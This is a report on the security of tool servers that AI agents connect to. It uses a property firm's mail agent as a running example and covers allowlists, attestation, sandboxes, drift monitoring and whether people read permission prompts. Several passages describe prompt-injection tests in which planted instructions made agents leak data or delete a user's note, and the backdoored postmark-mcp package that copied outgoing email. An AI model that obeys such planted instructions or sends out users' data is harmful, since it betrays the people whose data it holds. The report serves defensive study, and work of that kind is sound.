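| Sends data out | 190 | 96 |
| All three | 2 | 2 |

A deployer checking these servers one at a time would find that only two of them, or 0.15%, meet all three conditions on their own. But ten servers picked at random from the collection would together meet all three about 21% of the time, and twenty would do so about 60% of the time. Organisations don't choose servers at random, and many want mail, files and web search, which together meet all three conditions.

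The count probably understates the risk of mail servers. Among communication and email servers, Zhao and colleagues found 20 that could send data out and nine that could reach private data, but only three that took in outside content. They labelled most tools with only one capability, although a tool that reads email usually has at least two.

The researchers also tested ten combinations of real tools by planting instructions in content that the agent would read. They ran each attack ten times in Cursor, a programming application, with approval prompts turned off. Nine of the ten combinations leaked data at least once, and 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The most vulnerable combination, a web-page fetcher, a file reader and a Gmail tool, leaked data in eight of ten attempts. A single Microsoft 365 server, with tools for reading and sending mail, leaked data in three of ten. Newer models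 may resist these attacks better, but the attacks did not depend on any fault in the tools.

A deployer should therefore record which of the three conditions each tool meets, then check each agent's full set of tools. Model Context Protocol quotes a reader's suggestion that once an agent has taken in untrusted content, the host should block anything that could send data out, or require approval for it. For a mail agent, this restriction would apply from the first message it opened.

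### Removing tools from GitHub's server

Removing tools is often the easiest way to break the combination. GitHub's official server, which lets agents work with code and project discussions, has many tools that a deployer could remove. In August 2025, Willison (2025) reported Geoffrey Huntley's estimate that the server defined 93 tools. Their descriptions took up 55,000 tokens, the units in which models process text. A coding agent had about 176,000 tokens available, so the descriptions used nearly a third of them before the agent had done any work.

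In October 2025, GitHub (2025) reduced the default set to five groups of tools. In June, GitHub (2026) published the following numbers in the documentation for version 1.4.0.

| Configuration | Tools |
|---|---|
| Everything in the local server | 83 |
| Everything, including tools available only on the remote server | 87 |
| Default | 41 |
| Default, in read-only mode | About 25 |

Read-only mode removes about 16 tools from the default set, including ones for deleting files and merging code. It overrides other settings, so a tool that writes stays off even if somebody requests it by name. Model Context Protocol reported in March that about 17% of users had turned on read-only mode. A deployer can also list the exact tools it wants. GitHub (2025) found that loading only three to ten tools could take up about 60–90% less space than loading the default set.

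The number of tools is a poor measure of what the server can do, because GitHub has merged many of them. The tool `issue_write` now creates and updates issues, and GitHub (2025) combined adding, removing and reordering sub-issues into `sub_issue_write`. `label_write` can create, change or delete a label, so a deployer that chooses tools by name can't let the agent create labels without also letting it delete them.

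Read-only mode still lets the agent read private code and strangers' comments. If another server gives the same agent a way to send messages, all three conditions are met again. GitHub's "lockdown mode" addresses strangers' comments in public repositories by hiding or blocking certain content unless its author has permission to change the code.

These limits depend on the server's own code, which can have faults. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package* (2026) describes one in lockdown mode. When several people shared a server over the web, it ran everyone's lockdown checks with the first user's credentials. A deployer is better protected if it also removes tools in the host and gives the server a token with narrow permissions, so that one mistake doesn't disable every limit.

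### Allowlists and private registries

An allowlist is a list of the only servers or tools that an organisation's agents may use. A private registry is the organisation's own catalogue of approved servers, and some hosts can block any server that isn't in it.

GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) describes a central file where a company lists the servers that Copilot, GitHub's programming assistant, may and may not use. An entry can match a server's web address, the exact command that starts it, or the name a user gave it, so Norvane could write an entry for Quillmail in several ways if it used Copilot.

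| Entry | What it would also let through |
|---|---|
| The name `quillmail` | Any server that a user renames `quillmail` |
| `https://quillmail.cloud.example/mcp` | Whatever code the publisher puts at that address later |
| `https://*.cloud.example/*` | Servers run by the cloud provider's other customers |
| `npx quillmail-mcp` | Every later release |
| `npx quillmail-mcp@1.4.2` | The same release with newer dependencies, unless Norvane pins those too |

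GitHub warns that matching by name is a convenience, not a security control. Its private registries have the same weakness. According to GitHub's *MCP server usage in your company*, they match only a name or ID, and users can bypass them by editing configuration files. GitHub recommends the central file instead and is not prioritising further work on the registry feature, which is still in preview.

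Other products offer similar controls. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, lets an administrator deploy a fixed set of Model Context Protocol servers, provide some alongside the users' own, or filter which ones users add. Amp's *MCP Registry Allowlist* describes a registry that a company can impose on all users or only on named ones.

A deployer should check what happens when a control fails. Copilot blocks servers if the policy file is malformed, and Amp blocks all of them if it can't reach the registry. This may interrupt people's work, but it doesn't let unapproved servers through. A deployer should also check which applications enforce the list. GitHub's central file applies to the Copilot app, its command-line version and Visual Studio Code, so it doesn't stop an employee from connecting an unapproved server to another assistant.

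Most of these controls identify a server regardless of what its tools do, but ChatGPT's are more detailed. According to OpenAI, administrators can enable an app's read and write actions separately and decide whether actions added later start switched on. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* says that new apps in Enterprise and Edu workspaces are generally off until an administrator enables them. The division into read and write actions presumably relies on the annotations that publishers supply and OpenAI reviews, so a wrong annotation could put an action in the wrong group.

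### Attested admission

An allowlist also doesn't record how sensitive the data is. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* proposes adding this information, along with signed evidence that someone the deployer trusts has vouched for the server. Its author, Alfredo Metere of the software company Enclawed, wanted to connect the company's agent to Google's mail, calendar and file servers without giving it every tool they offered.

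1. The server's operator writes a short document that gives the server's identity, publisher, version and clearance, which is the most sensitive class of data it may handle. The document can also list the web hosts on which it is valid.
2. The holder of a key that the deployer trusts signs all these fields. If anyone changes a field later, the signature no longer matches.
3. The operator publishes the document at a fixed address on the server.
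4. Before connecting, the host downloads the document and confirms that it is for a tool server and has a signature. It then checks that the deployer trusts the key, that the key has not expired, and that its holder may vouch for this clearance.
5. The host verifies the signature, compares the clearance with the level the deployer requires, and checks the server's address against any list of hosts. In strict mode, it refuses the connection if any check fails.
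6. For each call, the host confirms that the tool is on the deployer's list for that server and repeats the clearance check. It logs its decisions in a form that reveals later tampering.

Clearances are ranked. The default scale runs from public (0) through internal (1), confidential (2) and restricted (3) to two higher levels. The host admits a server only if

rank(server's clearance) ≥ rank(required level)

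Norvane would first have to classify its own data. If it classed passport scans as confidential (level 2), a mail server cleared only for internal data (level 1) would fail the check. A mailbox containing both viewing requests and passport scans would need the same level as the scans.

Metere reports that all 48 automated tests passed. He also had a language model generate 27,025 different disguised tool names and 14,378 forged documents, and the host rejected every one without contacting a server. These numbers are less informative than they look, because the host accepts only exact tool names and the model had no trusted key to sign documents with. The tests were more useful when they exposed a flaw in an earlier version that let a valid document work on a different host. The optional host list now prevents this.

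In a test with Google's live Gmail server, the host allowed a tool on the permitted list and blocked one that was not. Google publishes no attestation document, so the host used an exception for servers that the deployer registered and signed for locally. The test therefore covered the tool list but not the check on a server's own attestation document.

A valid attestation shows that a trusted signer vouched for a server at a certain clearance. It does not identify the running program, because the signed fields contain no hash of the code. The operator could replace the program the next day and keep the attestation, which has no expiry date of its own. The proposal also does not protect against an admitted server that misuses its permitted tools. If `send_message` is permitted, a malicious email could still get the agent to call it.

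Deployers can use the tool list now without help from publishers, and it would prevent many of the worst calls. The signed document will be useful only when publishers provide it and deployers have signers they trust. Metere wants the protocol's maintainers to adopt a common format, since publishers have little reason to write a document that only one company's hosts can read.

### Sandboxes and the need to know what to limit

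Some deployers would rather not depend on declarations. A sandbox can stop a program from opening files or contacting addresses that the deployer has not permitted, however the program is described. Sandboxing works against dishonest publishers as well as careless ones. Model Context Protocol notes that developers of autonomous agents often prefer sandboxes because they find approval prompts disruptive. Errico and colleagues also want to keep unvetted code in a sandbox, and suggest sending all tool calls through a central gateway that applies the organisation's rules.

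Someone still has to decide which limits to set. Quillmail's sandbox has to allow a connection to the mail provider for Quillmail to work, and that connection is enough to send tenants' bank details to anyone with an email address. A network filter that checks only the destination can't distinguish a reply to a tenant from a message to a thief. To set a useful limit, the technician has to know that Quillmail can send mail and that its token gives it full control of the mailbox.

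Network limits are also weaker when an agent uses several servers. Errico and colleagues point out that the agent can carry data between systems that the network keeps apart. Remote servers run outside the deployer's sandbox.

A technician could learn what a local server needs by blocking everything and then allowing each connection that proves necessary. But if the server won't start until it can reach an unexplained address, the technician won't know whether it needs that connection to work or uses it to collect data for the publisher. If the publisher provides a list of required connections, the technician can compare it with the connections the server attempts.

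Declarations and sandboxes therefore work best together, with the declaration as a first draft of the sandbox's limits. If the publisher has left out an address, the sandbox blocks it and the technician can investigate. A publisher that asks for too much access is harder to catch because the sandbox will allow whatever the deployer accepted, so the deployer should spend most of its review time on broad requests.

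### Two decisions about a mail server

Suppose Quillmail came from a registered company that had answered all of Norvane's questions, signed a data-protection contract, named its subcontractors and promised notice of changes. Suppose also that Quillmail's annotations matched an independent tester's findings, and that the mail provider offered a permission that covered reading and sending but not deletion. The other case is the real Quillmail, which has an anonymous author and no contract.

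| | Full disclosure | Quillmail as it is |
|---|---|---|
| Remote version | Admit under the contract | Refuse |
| Local package | Not needed | Admit version 1.4.2 in a sandbox |
| `search_messages` and `read_message` | Use freely | Use freely, but only on a separate mailbox |
| `send_message` | Approve every message | Remove |
| `delete_message` | Remove | Remove |
| Mailbox permission | Read and send | Full control of the separate mailbox |

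Even if the publisher disclosed everything, Norvane would not let the agent send mail freely. Disclosure doesn't protect the agent from instructions in a stranger's email, and the mailbox meets all three of Willison's conditions, so an employee would have to check the recipient and text of each message. Norvane would also accept that it can't inspect the remote program and is relying on the contract.

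The technician removes the real Quillmail's sending and deletion tools in the host. This restrains the agent but not the package, whose token still gives it full control. Until Quillmail has a read-only mode, the firm uses a separate mailbox that receives copies of new enquiries and contains no passport scans or bank details. The firm also has the mail provider block outgoing messages from that mailbox. If Quillmail deletes a message or marks it as read, only the copy changes.

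The calendar server that the technician found earlier could undo this arrangement in either case, because a calendar invitation can carry text to an outside address. Norvane disconnects the calendar server and any tool that opens web pages from the mail agent. The agent can then draft a reply but has no tool to send it, so an employee checks the draft, copies it into the main mailbox and sends it.

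## Keeping the information current after approval

Norvane approved Quillmail 1.4.2 based on what its technician found at the time. Drift is change in a server or its published record after a review. Shen and colleagues use the term "rug pull" for a server whose behaviour changes after its initial audit, and list it among the threats to MCP users. Most drift is ordinary maintenance, but the deployer has to notice a change before it can judge whether the change is harmless.

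### Four things that can change separately

| What changes | Example | How to notice | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry record | The author lists a new remote address | Compare the record with a saved copy | Tools, which the record does not contain |
| Package | The author releases version 1.5.0 | Watch npm for releases, and compare the installed file with its saved hash | Work that the package passes to other machines |
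| Live tool list | `send_message` gains a field for blind copies | Request the list again and compare it with the reviewed one | New code behind the same list |
| Behaviour | `read_message` starts uploading what it reads | Repeat saved test calls, and read the logs of the mail provider and the network | Effects that appear in neither |

Any of these can change while the other three stay the same. For example, the operator of a remote server can replace all its tools without updating the registry record, and a publisher can rewrite the record without changing any code.

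MCP gives hosts two signals about changes to a tool list. A server can send a `list_changed` notice, but according to Model Context Protocol, only hosts that have subscribed to these notices receive them under the July 2026 version. With each list, the server must also send `ttlMs`, the number of milliseconds for which the host may reuse the list. McCaffrey (2026), in *TTL for List Results*, calls this number an estimate and "not a guarantee", because the server may change its tools sooner.

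Both signals keep the host's copy fresh, but neither ensures that anyone reviews a change. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, the official Python kit discards its stored list when a notice arrives. The next request brings in the new descriptions, whether or not a person has read them. The publisher's code also produces both signals, so a dishonest publisher can leave out the notice. Many servers have not adopted the new version of the protocol. When Wang and colleagues contacted 1,000 remote entries in November 2026, they could identify the protocol version for 549, and 400 of those showed only the older version, which has no `ttlMs`. A deployer should therefore request the list on its own schedule, with the same permissions as its agent, and compare the result with the list it reviewed.

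Behaviour is harder to monitor because there is no text to compare. The deployer has to save the results of some test calls and repeat the calls later. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with 59 tools on 16 published servers, chosen partly for their publishers' reputations. They made each call three times at the start, then repeated the calls 11 times over 77 days, keeping every server at the same version.

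Seven of the 59 tools changed their responses. Three belonged to a weather server and one recommended pages of Amazon's cloud documentation, so their answers depended on outside services. The other three belonged to servers that accepted a range of versions of one library. When the researchers reinstalled those servers, the wording of their error messages changed trivially, even though the servers' version numbers were the same.

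Making each call several times at the start prevents false alarms. After 24 hours, 12 tools had given some different answer, but only four had changed by more than their normal variation. Two of the others differed because of faults in the test set-up. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the method can miss a problem that matters for mail, because a tool that secretly copies data to an outsider can return exactly the same responses as before.

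### The postmark-mcp case

The blind-copying Postmark server mentioned earlier was such a tool. Koi, the security company that discovered it, reports that a developer copied the code of Postmark's official server from GitHub and published it on npm as `postmark-mcp`. The package worked as expected for 15 versions. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to an address on an outside domain.

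Postmark also says that 15 versions of the package built trust before version 1.0.16 added a backdoor. The company was not involved with the package and had not published its MCP server on npm before the incident.

Koi warns that such a tool can be legitimate "for months" before it turns malicious, but postmark-mcp turned malicious in about two days. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* dates version 1.0.0 to 15 September 2025 and version 1.0.18 to 17 September. The Hacker News (2025) dates version 1.0.16 to 17 September. Fifteen releases can look like a long record, so a deployer should check the release dates as well as the number of releases.

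The extent of the damage is unknown. Koi estimates that about 300 organisations were sending 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day through the package, but it presents this as a guess. The estimate assumes that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. The developer did not answer Koi's questions and deleted the package from npm. That prevented new installations, but existing copies continued to forward mail.

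Snyk published the code of version 1.0.18, so it is possible to work out which evidence would have exposed the copying.

| Evidence | Would it have helped? |
|---|---|
| A statement by Postmark of which packages were its own | Yes, before installation, because it had none on npm |
| The code changes since version 1.0.15 | Yes, the added line contained the outside address |
| The tool list | No, the address was fixed in the code and was not an input |
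| The version number the server reported to hosts | No, the code still gave it as 1.0.0 |
| The tool's reply | No, it gave only the message's ID, recipient and subject |
| The mail service's log | Yes, after the first copied email |
| A public malware notice | Yes, but nine days after the release |

OSV, a public database of flawed and malicious packages, published the malware notice, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), on 26 September. Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025), published the same day, lists no CVE number. A deployer whose software checked only for CVE numbers could have missed the warning.

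A deployer that waited two weeks before installing any new release would have avoided the malicious version. But waiting helps only if someone else examines the release in the meantime, which might not happen for a server as obscure as Quillmail. Waiting also delays security fixes, so those need a faster approval process.

Confirmation from Postmark that a package was genuine would have been useful evidence, but genuine packages can also turn malicious. OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025) records that in November 2025 a token-stealing worm spreading through npm compromised `@postman/postman-mcp-server`, a package under the name of the software company Postman. A deployer that had correctly identified the publisher would still have needed to examine the update.

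### How fast registry records change

Attacks like these are rare compared with routine edits. Gautam Bharti's *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* measured the edits by comparing 120 snapshots of the official registry, taken over 89 days from April to July 2026 and covering 19,099 entries. Within 30 days, at least one field changed in 11.9% of records, and the description changed in 3.3%. The share of records with any change was stable across three separate 30-day periods, at 11.4%, 11.9% and 12.3%.

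The descriptions in this study are the registry's summaries of whole servers, limited to 100 characters, and not the tool descriptions that a model reads. Bharti did not observe any live tools, so the study cannot show how often tools change. About three quarters of the records he followed never changed, but some of those servers may have replaced every tool they offered.

For a deployer with 50 approved servers that resemble the registry as a whole, the monthly figures would be

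50 × 0.119 ≈ 6 servers with a changed record

50 × 0.033 ≈ 2 servers with a changed description

A deployer that started from the daily rate could easily get a much higher figure. The median rate was 1.465% of records a day. Compounding it over 30 days gives

50 × (1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰) ≈ 18 servers with a changed record

which is three times too many. The formula treats every server as equally likely to change each day, regardless of what it did before. In reality, the same few servers change repeatedly. Suppose one of the 50 servers changed every day and the other 49 never did. The daily rate would be 2%, and compounding would predict 23 changed servers after a month, although only one had changed.

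The registry data show a less extreme version of this pattern. Bharti counted 15,805 changes from only 4,652 servers, and the most active 5% of servers made 61% of them. The daily rate is still useful for estimating how many changes will occur, but not how many servers will change. Fifty servers would produce about 22 changes a month (50 × 0.01465 × 30), mostly from the same half a dozen servers.

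New servers change more often than established ones. Among servers that Bharti could follow from their first week to their tenth, the rate fell from 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days to 6.9. A deployer should therefore expect more than six changed records a month if it approves mainly new servers, and fewer if it prefers older ones.

### Why checking the most changeable servers is not enough

Although a few servers account for most of the changes, a deployer who rechecks only those to save time could miss many others that change later. When Bharti ranked servers by their past description changes, the top 5% included only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions later changed.

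Past changes do help to predict future ones. In one comparison, 13.8% of servers with an earlier description change had another, compared with 2.8% of the rest. But only about 5% of servers had any earlier description change. Out of 1,000 servers, these rates would give

50 with an earlier change × 13.8% ≈ 7 later changes

950 without one × 2.8% ≈ 27 later changes

The top 5% would therefore include about 7 of the 34 servers that changed, or roughly 20%. The rates come from slightly different samples, so this matches Bharti's result only approximately. After checking those 50, the deployer has no history for ranking the other 950.

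The ranking also omits servers listed after it was made. These accounted for about half of the servers whose descriptions later changed, so rechecking the top 5% of the ranking caught only about 10% of all the servers that changed. An organisation that keeps approving new servers would have the same problem.

### Hash-triggered review and full sweeps

Bharti recommends storing a hash of the exact text reviewed and rechecking the text whenever the hash changes. Software can compare the hashes every day using very few resources, so people need to read only what has changed. He combines this with periodic sweeps, in which the deployer rechecks every server. For 50 servers, the workload would be roughly as follows.

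| Method | Servers to review in a month | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recheck the most changeable 5% | 2 or 3 | About a fifth of the known servers whose descriptions change | The rest |
| Recheck when a record's hash changes | About 6, some of them repeatedly | Every change still present at the next comparison | Changes outside the record |
| Sweep all servers monthly | 50 | Whatever the reviewer examines, up to a month late | Changes made and reversed between sweeps |

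Hash-triggered review should be the main method because it finds changes quickly and takes little work. It needs to cover the package and tool list as well as the registry record. Before hashing a tool list, the software should put the tools in a fixed order and leave out `ttlMs`, since neither the order nor that number affects what the tools do. Hashes cannot show whether behaviour has changed, so deployers still need sweeps that include test calls and logs.

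Sweeps can also catch reviews that were wrong from the start. Of the 18,543 current verdicts from the commercial scanner that Bharti runs, 747 referred to descriptions that the registry no longer published. In 379 of these cases, the text was already out of date when the scanner assessed it, because the scanner was using an old copy of the registry. Outsiders cannot check these counts, but the mistake is easy to make. A deployer should record when it fetched the text as well as when somebody reviewed it.

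His first comparison also produced 34 false alarms, because one program removed surrounding spaces before computing the hash and another did not. A deployer should use the same program for both hashes.

### Version histories

Kraishan examined the registry's version histories, which covered up to 11 months, and found that 51.1% of the 8,900 servers with several versions had changed their description, packages or remote addresses. That is 21% of all 21,643 servers, close to the 19% of records that Bharti found had changed after 89 days. The two studies cover different periods and define a change differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

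Of the servers with several versions, 40.6% had what Kraishan calls a silent change, where the identifiers stay the same but something else changes, such as the description or the host of the remote address. These servers had about three times the odds of a high-severity scanner alert. Many such alerts are false, and the changes may simply be a sign of careless maintenance, but silent changes are easy to check for and give a reason to look at a server more closely.

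Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days, so many publishers revise a record on the day they publish it. A deployer that reviews a server on its first day should check it again within a week.

The registry's histories do not include tools. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied tools by running 9,273 versions of 515 packaged servers. By the latest versions, publishers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. Checking registry records may therefore not be enough for most servers in that collection.

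Harmless changes can also disrupt an agent's work. Liu and colleagues had a language model make realistic changes to 123 servers and then tested 12 models on tasks that used those servers. Task completion scores fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one case, a tool for finding train tickets gained optional fields for the minimum and maximum price. The agent set both to zero and found no trains. Newer models may cope better, but a deployer should try its usual tasks on an updated server before switching to it.

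### Remote servers that stop working

Remote servers can also become unreachable while their registry records stay the same. Wang and colleagues contacted the same 1,000 addresses on 24 October and 24 November 2026, and the number they could not reach rose from 40 to 119. One host accounted for 47 of the November failures, and without its entries the number rose from 40 to 72. In November, 984 of the 1,000 records still listed the same address, so the registry gave little sign of the failures.

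Liu and colleagues found more failures among 1,869 remote servers listed on Smithery, a hosting platform. The share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% over 12 weekly checks. They also counted servers that answered with an error about the request, so the two studies do not measure quite the same thing. In *Exposed by Design*, 41.6% of the servers confirmed in one scan were missing from the next, three days later.

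A server outage is a security concern because somebody else may control the address when it starts working again. If a server is unreachable for more than a few days, the deployer should suspend its approval and remove the stored login. Before reconnecting it, the deployer should check who owns the domain and compare the tool list with the approved one.

### A review schedule

The following schedule would suit a small organisation. The intervals are a matter of judgement, and they should be shorter for a server that can read private data or send messages.

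| When | What to check | What to do about a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Each time a local server starts | Hashes of the package and its dependencies | Do not start the server |
| Daily, by software | Registry record, tool list, new releases, advisories and malware notices | Block any changed tool until somebody has read the change |
| One week after approving a new server | The same items, read by a person | Update the record or reconsider the approval |
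| Monthly | Saved test calls, and logs of recipients and network connections | Investigate anything outside the normal variation |
| Every six months | Publisher, permissions, contract, and whether anyone still uses the server | Renew or withdraw the approval |

Approval should lapse if nobody completes the six-monthly review. Otherwise, a server that everyone has forgotten will keep its access indefinitely.

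Some events should prompt a review before the next scheduled one, including a change of owner or remote host, a security incident, and an update the deployer wants to install. Giving the agent another server should also prompt a review, even if the existing servers are unchanged, because the new combination may leak private data.

Six weeks after Norvane approves Quillmail, the daily check finds version 1.5.0. It contains the read-only mode, which Norvane's technician wrote and the author accepted. Version 1.4.2 keeps running while the technician compares the code of the two releases. The author has also replaced the library that reads HTML email, so the technician's note about the flaw in the old library no longer applies. The technician searches for advisories about the new one.

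In read-only mode, the tool list contains two tools instead of four, so its hash no longer matches the saved one, as the technician expected. The login page now requests only read permission, so the mail provider will refuse any attempt to send, delete or mark a message. The technician repeats the test calls, saves the new hashes and approves version 1.5.0. Norvane then revokes the old token, because it still gives full control of the mailbox.

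## Whether deployers act on the information

Norvane's technician read Quillmail's code, found a false read-only claim and kept the server away from the firm's main mailbox. Information about a tool server protects a deployer only if someone receives and reads it, it changes a decision, and the new decision prevents harm.

| Stage | At Norvane | What a study would need to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Received | The technician obtained the tool list, the code and an advisory about a library | Whether the information gets to whoever decides |
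| Read | The technician compared the `read_message` annotation with the code | What people look at and understand |
| Changed a decision | Norvane removed `send_message` | Choices made with the information and without it |
| Reduced harm | Unknown, because nobody can tell what would have happened otherwise | Incidents among similar deployers with and without the information |

The best measurements cover the first stage and come from the source code of host applications. Studies of whether people read what they are shown mostly involve programmers approving an agent's commands, not organisations choosing tool servers. There is little evidence on how the information affects decisions, and even less on how it affects harm.

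### What host applications let people see and stop

A deployer can act on information about a tool call only if the host records the call, lets somebody switch the tool off beforehand, or holds the call until a person approves it. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) looked for these controls in 1,723 open-source host applications on GitHub. The study left out projects with fewer than ten stars and used a language model to classify the code of the rest. The model was right 98.3% of the time on 50 applications that the researchers had labelled by hand.

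| Controls in the code | Share of applications |
|---|---|
| Logs of tool activity | 90.8% |
| A way to switch servers or tools off | 77.2% |
| An approval step that blocks the call | 37.2% |
| Logs and switches, but no approval step | 40.0% |
| Neither switches nor an approval step | 20.0% |

A deployer usually sees a log entry after the tool has run, so the log can help an investigation but can't stop the tool from deleting a mailbox. A switch that turns off tools is more useful to a deployer that has already learned something about a server. Norvane used one to remove Quillmail's sending and deletion tools.

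These figures belong to the first stage because they show which controls exist, not how many deployers use them. The 37.2% may also understate what an office worker would find, because about three in ten of the programs were developers' testing tools or background infrastructure, where an approval step may make less sense than in an assistant.

Software can also ship with its approval step switched off. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, traced what happens by default to an ordinary tool call in 41 popular open-source hosts (25 finished applications and 16 software kits for building agents).

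| What the host does by default | Hosts |
|---|---|
| Asks a person before ordinary calls | 7 |
| Decides from the tool's annotations | 1 |
| Has a language model decide | 1 |
| Runs the call without an approval step | 32 |

The 32 hosts without an approval step were 16 of the applications and all 16 kits. Most of the kits let developers add an approval step, but a company that builds its own agent will not have one unless someone adds it.

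Declaring a tool destructive changed nothing in 39 of the 41 hosts. Some of them prompt the user whether or not a tool is declared destructive, and the rest don't prompt even when it is. However, one of the 39, the code editor VS Code, skips the prompt for tools marked read-only, so a publisher's label can still have an effect there.

The exception is Codex CLI, OpenAI's programming agent, which uses annotations to decide whether to ask for approval before calling a tool. It skips this step for a non-destructive tool only if the tool also works in a closed domain. It would therefore still ask before calling Quillmail's `send_message`, which the publisher declared non-destructive but not closed-domain.

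When a host doesn't ask the user to confirm a destructive action, the server rarely does so either. A server can send a question for the host to show the user, a feature called elicitation, but many hosts don't support it. Yao and colleagues estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation step of their own (95% confidence interval 82–95%). Their definition of destructive is broader than the protocol's and includes sending messages, moving money and running arbitrary commands. One server for mapping software skips its own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves", but 32 of the 41 hosts did not gate them.

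The researchers paired 269 destructive tools with each of the 25 applications. In 60.7% of the pairs, the tool would run without any enforced approval. That is close to the share of applications without an approval step (16 of 25, or 64%), because the servers' own checks made little difference. Adding seven closed-source applications, such as Claude Code and Cursor, lowered the share of pairs without enforced approval to 47.5%. In live runs, instructions planted in a tool's output led several inexpensive models to delete a note that the user had not asked them to delete.

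These percentages describe software defaults, not observed deployments. An administrator may have turned approval on, or a user may have clicked "always allow". Each application also counts equally, however many people use it.

### The price of asking more often

As a remedy, a host could follow the protocol's cautious defaults and ask for confirmation before every call unless the publisher has declared the tool read-only or non-destructive. Yao and colleagues calculated how this would affect the 25 applications.

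| | Current defaults | Ask unless the tool is declared safe |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive tools that run without approval | 60.7% | 5.4% |
| Harmless tools for which the host asks | 32.5% | 82.6% |

The second row covers only harmless tools that a rule-based program flagged as possibly destructive, for instance because of a verb in the name. It doesn't show how many prompts a user would see in total, because that also depends on how often the agent calls each tool.

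The 5.4% are destructive tools that their publishers declare read-only or non-destructive. Quillmail's `send_message` would be among them, because the protocol doesn't count sending as destructive. Asking for approval before using any tool not declared read-only would catch it, but would produce even more prompts.

Whether the remedy is worth its price depends on how carefully people read the prompts.

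### Whether people read what they approve

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115 others. The 107 who answered the questions about permission requests could select several answers.

| Reported habit | Share |
|---|---|
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
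| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Look harder at requests to write, delete or gain privileges | 76.6% |

One interviewee said that careful review defeats the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Others read requests closely only when they were unexpected, or were less careful when the agent was working in a sandbox. In the survey, 58.9% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, so a majority would have refused what Norvane's office manager originally wanted.

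This survey covers the second stage, but only through self-reports. The researchers recruited through their own contacts and social media, and people who volunteer for a survey on permissions may care more about permissions than most people do. Salerno and colleagues suspect that the true share who became less careful is higher than the third who admitted it.

Observed behaviour looks worse. In an experiment reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers worked on programming tasks with an agent that asked for permission as it went. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

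The experiment tests reading and deciding together, so it cannot show whether a tester who approved the command overlooked it or read it without seeing the danger. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, which could have made them careless, but they knew somebody was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual.

Anthropic also had a product to promote. Its auto mode replaces most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The company made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026 and announced in October that most Claude apps would follow. This commercial interest is a reason for some caution about the comparison with auto mode, but it less easily explains the decline during a session, which also matches what the practitioners said about themselves.

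Field data from the same company are less conclusive. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, but careful readers would do the same if nearly all the commands were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents, which suggests that people pay more attention to a few substantial questions than to many small ones. However, they may also reject a plan simply because it would produce the wrong program.

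Many people turn the prompts off, which is the clearest sign of fatigue. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed. The Decoder, citing other Anthropic data, reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and that experienced users give the agent more freedom.

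Older research on phones and web browsers suggests the same. Salerno and colleagues cite studies that found users paid limited attention to Android permission requests and had limited understanding of them. In studies of browser warnings, the way a warning was presented affected how people responded, and people paid less attention when warnings were repeated.

The effect of repetition very likely carries over to tool servers, since Anthropic's testers showed the same decline. Understanding could be worse with agents than with phones, because a phone's prompt concerns a fixed resource, such as the camera, while an agent's concerns an action that a model has just composed. The person has to judge what that action will do and whether it belongs to the task. The finding about presentation is more encouraging, because it means a better prompt might help.

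### How extra prompts can cancel their own benefit

The host study and the Anthropic experiment can be combined to estimate what asking more often would achieve. The share of dangerous calls that people stop is roughly

share that reach a person × share that the person refuses

Under the current defaults, the user would be asked in about 35% of the pairs of applications and destructive tools. Asking unless a tool is declared safe would raise this to about 94%. Using the testers' refusal rates gives

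Current defaults: 0.35 × 0.136 ≈ 5%

More prompts, same attention: 0.94 × 0.136 ≈ 13%

More prompts, tired users: 0.94 × 0.05 ≈ 5%

In the third case, fatigue eliminates the whole gain, and even in the second, people would let through most of the dangerous calls. The calculation is only an illustration, because it counts each pairing of a tool with an application as a call and applies refusal rates for programming commands to all kinds of tools.

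When a deployer sets up a server, it should therefore use what it knows about the server to reduce the number of later prompts. If it removes the tools nobody needs and lets searches of harmless data run without a prompt, prompts will be rarer and more likely to matter.

Some researchers are trying to make permission prompts less repetitive. ConLeash, a system for MCP permissions, reuses an earlier approval only when a call uses the same tool and its arguments fall within set limits. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) compared ConLeash with an ordinary prompt, but the study had 16 participants and relied largely on their own ratings. Such a test can show whether people like a design, but not whether it stops dangerous calls.

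### Whether information changes the choice

No published trial appears to have given one group of deployers accurate disclosures about tool servers, withheld them from another, and compared which servers each group connected. Such a trial would directly measure the third stage, whether deployers act on the information. It would be fairly cheap, since a mock catalogue and a few dozen technicians would be enough for a start.

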